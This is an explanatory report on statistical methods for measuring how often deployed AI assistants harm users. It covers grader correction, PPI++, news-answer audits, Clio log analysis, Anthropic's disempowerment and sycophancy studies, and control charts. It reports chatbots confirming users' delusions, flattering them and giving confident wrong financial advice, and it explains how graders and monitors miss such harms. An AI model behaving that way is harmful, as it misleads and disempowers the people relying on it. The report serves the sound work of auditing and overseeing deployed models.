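| Harm rises and errors become more convincing | 1.2% | 66% | 99.0% | 1.78% |

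A fall of 0.2 percentage points in specificity raises the flagged rate by more than the real increase in harm does. If the office kept using a specificity of 99% in the formula, it would report a harm rate of 1.25% even though the assistant hadn't changed. In the last row, the update harms a fifth more people, but the flagged rate doesn't rise because the update also makes wrong answers harder to recognise.

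Dobi and colleagues draw the same lesson from Pinterest, where harms are rarer. If 0.1% of items are harmful, a grader that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones roughly doubles the measured rate. They therefore tune their grader mainly to avoid false flags, and don't trust a sudden rise until someone has checked it. After an alert, the company has the model label the same items again and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and the benefits assistant's false-flag rate is more than half of its measured rate.

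Vendors often report how often a grader agrees with experts, which doesn't supply the numbers the formula needs. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, says in *Introducing NewsBench* that it tuned its graders until they reached 86% agreement with its experts' consensus. That may be adequate for Forum AI's purpose, since it found factual errors in about 30% of responses. But for a harm that occurs in 1.0% of conversations, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the experts 99% of the time.

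### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

The office can learn the grader's sensitivity and specificity only by having people label some of the same conversations. The number of labels it needs depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the model's labels on up to 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, it recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and the two accuracy figures at random. It redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other. A deployer would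 redraw whole users for the same reason.

A check of that size would be too small to help the benefits office, which is trying to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points. With 91 correct out of 94, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%, so between 1% and 9% of harmless conversations might be wrongly flagged.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, put this uncertainty into a formula. Write θ for the true rate, *p* for the flagged rate, *n* for the number of conversations the model grades, and *m₁* and *m₀* for the numbers of harmful and harmless conversations that people label. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

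**[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²**

Grading more conversations with the model shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and when harm is rare the specificity term dominates, because (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to zero. If people label 1,000 harmless conversations, uncertainty about specificity alone gives a margin of about 0.77 percentage points, even if the model grades all million conversations.

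Calculating the harm rate directly from the human labels can be more precise than using those labels to correct a model's estimate. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven language models they tested as judges of pairs of chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better answer. Correcting Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as precise as using the human labels alone, and on an easier benchmark, correcting a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, was more precise. The model's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%, far from a 1.0% harm rate. With a sensitivity of 80%, the benefits office's grader would need a specificity of about 99.5% for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be worth using.

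There is a better way to combine the two sets of labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For a harm rate, it works like this:

**estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in all conversations − flagged rate in the human-labelled sample)**

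Suppose people find harm in 1.05% of their random sample. The model flags 1.85% of that sample but only 1.79% of all conversations. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious conversations, so the 1.05% figure is probably a little high. The original method sets λ to 1 and gives 1.05 + (1.79 − 1.85) = 0.99%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this model the best value is about 0.44, which gives 1.02%.

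The difference between the methods is large when harm is rare. If the model grades every conversation and people label a random 10,000, the margins around a true rate of 1.0% are approximately:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.20 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.26 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.21 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.44 | ±0.16 points |

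Two of the three ways of using the grader are worse than ignoring it, because its many false flags add noise. PPI++ gives the grader's flags less weight, and if the grader is useless, that weight (λ) falls to zero, leaving the human estimate. With this grader, PPI++ would let the office detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% with about 27,000 human labels in each period instead of 42,600, though people would still have to read tens of thousands of conversations.

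A better grader would save more, but graders' accuracy varies a lot with the task. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers only 68.34% of the time, in a dataset of about 55,000 comparisons. Checking a benefit amount against a published rule should be easier, because preferences are partly a matter of taste.

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, so any mistake the human graders share carries over into the corrected rate. Pinterest checks its model against the majority vote of three human labels. It also keeps a "golden set" of items labelled by experts, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes as its benchmark for graders.

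### Checking the grader again after an update

Human labels are expensive, so a deployer will want to reuse old ones. Whether it can depends on what has stayed the same.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if the labelled sample has a different harm rate from the conversations under study. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay constant. On this argument, the office could measure both once, in January, and apply the correction all year.

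An update to the assistant can break that condition, because a grader may find one version's mistakes easier to recognise than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which two language models graded the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When the Rogan–Gladen correction used the same grader accuracy figures for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected grades also put Gemma behind, but by only 12 or 13 points.

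The correction failed because both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. One grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this score, so a low score magnifies any error in the inputs. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points, nearly three times its true size.

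These graders were far weaker than the benefits office's, which scores 0.79, and a good grader would not produce errors of 30 points. But the office cares about 0.2 points, and Fiedler's results suggest that even a mild mismatch matters. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the graders showed no clear difference in quality between them, but the shared correction still produced a false gap of 6 to 9 points.

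The safest course is to label a fresh random sample from each version of the assistant and use PPI++. The office should also record which version of the grader it used, because the grader is a language model that its provider may update too. After an update, the office can run the new grader on conversations that people have already labelled, which costs almost nothing.

### An outside audit of AI answers about news

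Outsiders can't draw a random sample from a company's logs, so they usually write their own questions and grade the AI's answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such audits. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) covers 22 broadcasters across 18 countries and 14 languages.

The organisers chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One broadcaster worked in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 in total. After refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody could review were excluded, 2,709 remained.

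271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment and context. For each, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

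They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and some issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

The formula for a random sample gives the 45% a margin of about 2 points, which is too small because the 2,709 answers came from just 30 questions and the rate of significant issues varied widely between them. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Another 30 questions could have given quite a different overall rate. The 45% is also not an estimate of how often people get bad answers about the news, because the organisers picked questions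 on which most of the broadcasters had published material and asked the assistants to use those broadcasters' sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely do.

The quality checks may also have lowered the figure. Project teams reviewed every significant issue that journalists marked, which removes false flags, but EBU does not describe a similar search for issues they missed.

The audit is better suited to comparisons, since all four assistants faced the same questions. The BBC had also run an earlier round, and in its own data the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two. The assistants have changed a lot since mid-2025, so the figures are now useful mainly for illustrating the method.

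In a more recent audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Some gave outdated figures as current, which Full Fact notes can affect people's rights and entitlements, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Asking daily shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, but 22 questions are too few to represent what the public asks.

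Results also depend on the kind of question. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. When asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, popular chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot could do well on this test and badly on the EBU's, because recognising a well-known falsehood is different from keeping up with a changing story.

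### Harms that the text does not show

All of these methods depend on someone being able to tell from the conversation that it was harmful, which may be impossible when the advice is wrong but plausible. For *Can you trust AI?* (Laughlin), the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave confident advice that might have led the user to break the tax rules. A grader who didn't know the limit would have judged the answer helpful.

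Users are in the same position. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, noted in its research that people follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgement above their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

One remedy is to give graders the right answers. The Open Data Institute generated more than 22,000 questions and answers about public services from the British government's website and used them to test 11 models. It found that accuracy varied widely, with a long tail of poor answers. The benefits office could likewise give its graders the rules in force on each date and an entitlement calculator. Graders could then catch a wrong housing supplement, but they would miss advice that was wrong only because the claimant had mistyped her income, unless the rubric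 also counted the assistant's failure to check it as an error.

Labeling more conversations does not correct for harms that graders miss. If a careful expert can recognize only 60% of the harmful conversations, the audit will estimate a true rate of 1% as about 0.6%, however many conversations the office reads. The update will then appear as a rise from 0.6% to 0.72%, and detecting it will take about 71,000 conversations in each period instead of 42,600. If the update introduces mostly errors that graders miss, the measured rate may not rise at all.

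The office has to look outside the conversation to find those errors. It could randomly sample a few thousand claimants, with their consent, and compare what the assistant told them with what they claimed and what they were owed. A caseworker would need to check whether each underpaid claimant had followed the advice, because some underpayments will have other causes. This process is slow, but the office could then use the small, expensive sample to correct the cheaper grades on all the other conversations, as prediction-powered inference does with human labels.

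## Automated analysis of large conversation logs

An audit counts only the harms its rubric describes. The benefits office's rubric covers wrong amounts, rules and deadlines. If the assistant began talking claimants out of appeals they could win, graders might read dozens of these conversations and mark them all harmless. Automated log analysis can reveal such a pattern. Language models summarise very large numbers of conversations, software groups the summaries, and analysts look through the groups for anything unexpected.

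People can't read logs on this scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

### How Clio works

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a log-analysis system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

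1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Each answer is a "facet". Software calculates simpler facets, such as the number of turns, directly.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the answers that lie close together.
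3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model checks the remaining summaries and removes any group whose summary still includes private information.
5. Clio arranges what is left in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts can browse it and colour the groups by size, growth or any other facet.

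Analysts therefore see that many people asked about a topic, but not who they were or what they wrote. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that price, the benefits office could process a week of conversations for about $490.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort chats by topic, but little evidence that it would separate right answers from wrong ones, because correct and incorrect answers about the housing supplement are on the same topic.

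### Finding a harm that nobody has defined

Suppose the office asks a model what the assistant advised each claimant to do. After the update, the group titled "Advise claimant not to appeal" grows from 300 conversations a week to 2,400. This is still less than 0.25% of all conversations, and the audited harm rate doesn't change because the rubric doesn't mention appeals. But an analyst who sorts the groups by growth would find this one near the top, even without suspecting a problem beforehand. The analyst still has to recognise that the advice is bad, because the software groups conversations only by similarity.

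Anthropic's published examples mostly concern misuse. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because its staff didn't think they could list every risk in advance.

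Grouping conversations can also show where a grader goes wrong, which an overall accuracy figure would not. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's safety filters had flagged its conversations. The two mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.71). Where they disagreed, the filters had flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

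This approach works best when a new harm is concentrated in one topic. If the 2,000 extra harmful conversations a week all involve one misread housing rule, a small group of conversations could grow to several times its size, but if they are spread across every topic, each kind of wrong answer becomes only a fifth more common and no group stands out. The privacy step can also hide rare harms. A mistake that occurs in 400 of a million conversations would appear about 40 times in a sample of 100,000, which is below a minimum group size of 50.

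The size of a group is not a harm rate, because the group's title may not fit every conversation in it. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as a source of leads that need checking. The office could read some of the conversations about appeals, add bad advice on appeals to its rubric, and measure how common such advice is in the next random sample.

### The study of 1.5 million conversations

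In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, which combined grouping with grading to study how often conversations with Claude might leave people less in charge of their own beliefs and choices. They consider someone disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions go against her values.

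A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. The study therefore measures disempowerment *potential*, of three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI could give the user false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on him through the television.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, for instance by sending a partner a message that the AI wrote.

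The study also rates four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

To help define these categories, the team first had a model summarise conversations that users had submitted as feedback, then grouped the summaries. A deployer could likewise explore its logs before deciding what to count.

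The main sample was 1,499,397 randomly selected conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as most coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales.

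Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Mild cases are many times more common and much less worrying. Letting a mistaken statistic pass could be rated mild, while a severe rating requires something like confirming a delusion or making up information.

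The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (the company's chart shows about 9.5%). The rate was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If Claude's users moved from coding to personal problems, the overall rate would rise even if Claude behaved as before.

### How accurate the ratings are

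To check the grader, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on the seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a four-level scale, a grader that rated everything "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except the severe ones.

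Fifty conversations are also too few to validate a rate of 1 in 1,300. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations severe for reality distortion, roughly 1% of those it graded. If it wrongly rated one conversation in a hundred severe, those errors alone could account for the whole figure, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low.

I doubt that false positives account for most of the 1 in 1,300 figure, because the summaries of the severe groups describe alarming exchanges. In one group, the AI used words like "CONFIRMED" and treated everyday technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against the user. But the true rate could still be noticeably different. The study's confidence intervals cover sampling error but not the grader's mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

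The screening step lowers the measured rates. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Grouping the graded conversations exposed another mistake that the percentages alone would not have shown. Opus was supposed to flag users who treated the AI as an authority, but in a sizeable set of the flagged conversations, users did the opposite and made the AI call them "Master".

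### Potential harm and actual harm

A severe rating means a conversation could easily have led someone astray, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment in conversations with moderate or severe potential. For reality distortion, the signs included users saying "you've opened my eyes" and then acting on a false belief, for example by ending a relationship. For action distortion, users typically sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it.

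The researchers found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. These were about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about a fiftieth of those with that level of potential for action distortion. They found no such signs for value judgements.

The real figures may be much higher, because people who regret sending a message may never tell Claude, and those who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false. But the team could check these ratings against only a handful of examples, so some of the cases may be spurious.

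The 1 in 1,300 therefore shouldn't be put into the formula for total harm. The study doesn't show what people would have believed or done without Claude, and some might have sent a worse message on their own. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it treated the number of conversations in which the assistant gave an unchecked figure as the number of claimants who lost money.

Analysis that judges each conversation alone also misses some risks that appear only when someone reads several together, as in studies that follow the same users over time. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

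### The rise in 2025

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for too short a time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

There are several possible explanations:

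- **New models.** The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump.
- **More personal conversations.** High-risk subjects did become more common in the sample, but the rates also rose within those subjects.
- **Different users or habits.** More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or people may have become more willing to confide in an AI.
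- **Fewer complaints about other things.** If better models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had less reason to send feedback about them.

Under the last explanation, the share of rated conversations that are disempowering could rise even though the AI treats nobody any worse. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about broken code. If a better model halves the complaints, 40 of the remaining 750 conversations are disempowering, and the share rises from 4% to 5.3%.

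Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right, and the data aren't enough to tell. A deployer can avoid some of this problem by grading a random sample every month and keeping the counts after it deletes the conversations. But it can't regrade deleted conversations when it changes its definitions or its grader, so it would also need a small archive of conversations that users have agreed to let it keep.

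### Users liked the flagged conversations

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who seemed to have acted on a false belief also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, but this is partly true by definition, because the grader looked for regret when identifying those cases.

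Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply, so the finding doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. It is still a serious problem for any organisation that uses ratings to decide what to review. If the benefits office read only the conversations with a thumbs-down, it would tend to miss the ones in which the assistant had pleasantly agreed with a claimant's mistake.

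Ratings can also affect how an AI behaves, because developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the AI. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and found that choosing the ones the model scored highest made little difference to the share that were disempowering. So the scores didn't strongly favour disempowering answers, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have done, but they didn't discourage them either.

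### OpenAI's figures count weekly users

The estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company gave separate figures for users and messages:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
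| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns measure different things. A person counts as one user however many messages she sends. The 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. If each claimant had two conversations a week with the benefits assistant and no one was harmed twice, harm in 1.0% of conversations would mean harm to 2.0% of users.

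None of these is a harm rate. OpenAI came closer to measuring its own effect when it estimated how much an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines. The estimated reduction was 65% in conversations involving severe mental health symptoms and in those involving suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. But for real traffic it reported only these reductions, not the underlying rates, so readers can't work out how many poor responses remained.

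OpenAI warns that false positives are hard to avoid when a condition is rare, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions change. Human experts don't provide a firm standard either, since clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable.

### Later releases measure other things

The next large release on harmful behaviour was Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026). The company narrowed a million conversations to about 639,000 from different users and found that roughly 6% of these asked for personal guidance. A Claude model then found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

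In response, Anthropic identified situations in which Claude tended to give in, such as when users pushed back, and built artificial training conversations around them. In tests that began with real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data because many other things changed between the two models.

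OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show how often people use ChatGPT and for what, which helps measure exposure but not harm. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a more relevant figure from a document that an employee leaked to the New York Times. The document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of it about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's own researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

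ChatGPT's users may ask for advice more than twice as often as Claude's, but the gap may also reflect different definitions, since Anthropic counted only people asking what they themselves should do and OpenAI may have counted more broadly. Rates of harm are also hard to compare. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users, and Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, or 0.08%. These figures don't show that attachment is twice as common on ChatGPT, because OpenAI counted users, Anthropic counted conversations, and the two defined attachment differently.

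Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so another company could run the same test on its own logs. Several groups have also proposed common categories of harm.

### Claude grading Claude

In the disempowerment study, Claude models wrote the AI side of the conversations, screened, graded and summarised them, and sorted the summaries by theme. A Claude model also interviewed a researcher to help set the boundaries between severity levels. The April study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge Claude's sycophancy.

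A grader may share the faults of the model it grades. If Claude tends to treat a certain kind of flattery as acceptable, another Claude model may not flag it. For the benefits assistant, the shared fault could be a simple factual error. If the underlying model learned an old version of a housing rule, a grader built on the same model could well mark the old figure as correct, and the office would then measure a harm rate that is too low.

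Neither study measures the size of this effect. Using a grader from a different company would help, though models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. Giving the grader the current rules is better when such rules exist. There is no rulebook for something like flattery, so the main safeguard is having many human labels. In the disempowerment study, one person provided these labels.

### What outsiders can check

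Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, show how outsiders can study private logs without seeing them. The Stanford team wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran Clio on 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and gave them only aggregate data. The team found that 12% of the conversations they could rate were high-stakes, meaning that a mistake would be irreversible or have major consequences. The share was about 24% in legal and financial guidance. A deployer could use a similar question to find where errors are likely to do the most harm.

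The arrangement lets outsiders choose the questions but gives them little ability to check the answers. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations, where the model at first agreed with human labels 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they used the same ten conversations for the rewriting and the final score, the 100% agreement is little evidence of how well the model did on the other quarter of a million. Anthropic also removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5%, before sharing the data, so the study doesn't cover them.

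Researchers without a company's help have to rely on what people post in public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The analysis found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Without usage data, the researchers couldn't say how common such use was or what had caused the increase.

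Deployers may get less help from providers than they expect. Clio's 2024 public results excluded all business customers, including those who build their own products on Claude. If the benefits assistant ran on Claude, those results wouldn't have covered its conversations, and the office would have to analyse its own logs.

### What privacy costs

Letting analysts read every conversation would put users' privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) notes that unusual language can be enough to identify someone, and recommends limiting access and keeping less data instead of relying on redaction alone. Clio's layers of protection preserve privacy much better than giving analysts raw logs. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information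 in the groups that analysts would see. But Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that this kind of protection can fail.

The same protections can hide harm to small groups. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. That is sensible, but it means analysts might never see a fault that hurt only one village's claimants. The 2024 version of Clio didn't support analysis by location at all, so it couldn't have revealed that a lender's model penalised a few postcodes. Shao and colleagues later had data by country, which is still far too coarse to show such a pattern.

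Analysts who see only summaries also can't check them. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that summaries didn't always match the conversations behind them. An analyst may learn from a summary that the assistant told 2,400 claimants they shouldn't appeal, but would need the transcripts to find out whether the advice was wrong, what the claimants had asked, and whether the assistant had misread a rule or date.

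For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The benefits office could similarly let most analysts see only groups, and allow a few caseworkers to open the conversations in a suspicious group. It would need to keep the link between conversations and claimants because it can't repay an underpaid claimant, or tell her that she can still appeal, without identifying her.

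## Detecting a change in the harm rate with control charts

Suppose the benefits office grades a random sample of conversations every day and usually finds about 20 harmful ones. Today it found 27. The assistant may have got worse, or today's sample may have contained more harmful conversations by chance. A control chart, which plots a measure over time against limits, helps the office distinguish the two.

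### Ordinary variation and assignable causes

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts to separate two sources of variation (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, 2024). Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter that any stable process produces, such as chance differences between daily samples. An assignable cause is a specific change that people can look for and perhaps remove, such as a faulty update to the assistant.

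A process with only common-cause variation is called "in control". An assistant that has given bad advice at the same rate since its first day is in control, because the term refers to stability and not quality.

Even if the harm rate hasn't changed, ordinary variation means the office will find more than 20 harmful conversations on about 44% of days. Investigating each of those days would waste its staff's time and might lead them to withdraw a good update.

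### A chart for the benefits assistant

Suppose people correctly grade 2,000 random conversations a day. At a harm rate of 1.0% they expect to find 20 harmful ones, and the standard deviation of the daily count is:

**√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 4.45**

By convention, the upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean, or 20 + 3 × 4.45 = 33.4, so the chart signals on any day with 34 or more harmful conversations. Shewhart justified the convention with a theorem that, for any distribution, at most about 11% of a stable process's points can fall outside limits this wide. Usually far fewer do, and this chart would give a false alarm about once every 390 days.

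After the update raises the harm rate to 1.2%, the expected daily count is 24, well below the limit. The chance of reaching 34 on a given day is only about 3%, so the chart takes about 33 days on average to signal. (A common bell-curve approximation gives 39 days because it understates the chance of a very high count.) Half the time the wait is under about 23 days, but one time in ten it is over 75. At $30,000 a week, an average wait costs claimants about $140,000.

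A Shewhart chart compares each point with the control limit separately. Ten days in a row with 25 or 26 harmful conversations each would be strong evidence of a change, but none of the daily counts would cross the limit.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next:

**S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)**

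On each day t, the office counts the harmful conversations found, x_t, and adds x_t − k to a running sum, S. The reference value k lies between the normal daily count and the count that the office wants to detect. If the sum would fall below zero, the office resets it to zero so that a long run of low counts can't hide a later problem. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit, h.

The midpoint between 20 and 24 is 22. For counts like these, a slightly better value comes from comparing how likely each count is at the two rates:

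**k = (24 − 20) / ln(24 / 20) = 21.9**

Before the update, the daily count averages 1.9 below k, which keeps pulling S back towards zero. Afterwards it averages 2.1 above k, so S tends to climb. With h set at 22, the first nine days might look like this:

| Day after the update | Harmful conversations | Count minus k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | +3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 22 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27 | +5.1 | 8.3 |
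| 4 | 21 | −0.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 26 | +4.1 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 24 | +2.1 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 28 | +6.1 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 23 | +1.1 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 25 | +3.1 | 23.9 (signal) |

The highest count was 28, which would not have triggered a signal on the Shewhart chart. On average, this CUSUM signals roughly 10 days after the update and gives a false alarm about once every 400 days. The extra losses before the signal are about $45,000 instead of $140,000, for the same amount of grading.

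### Delay against false alarms

The average run length is the average time before a chart signals. A chart has a long one when nothing has changed, which is the time between false alarms, and ideally a short one after a real change, which is the delay. Moving the limit changes both:

| Chart | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, signal at 34 or more | 390 | 33 |
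| Shewhart, signal at 31 or more | 75 | 11 |
| CUSUM, h = 15 | 100 | 7 |
| CUSUM, h = 22 | 400 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 30 | 1,800 | 14 |

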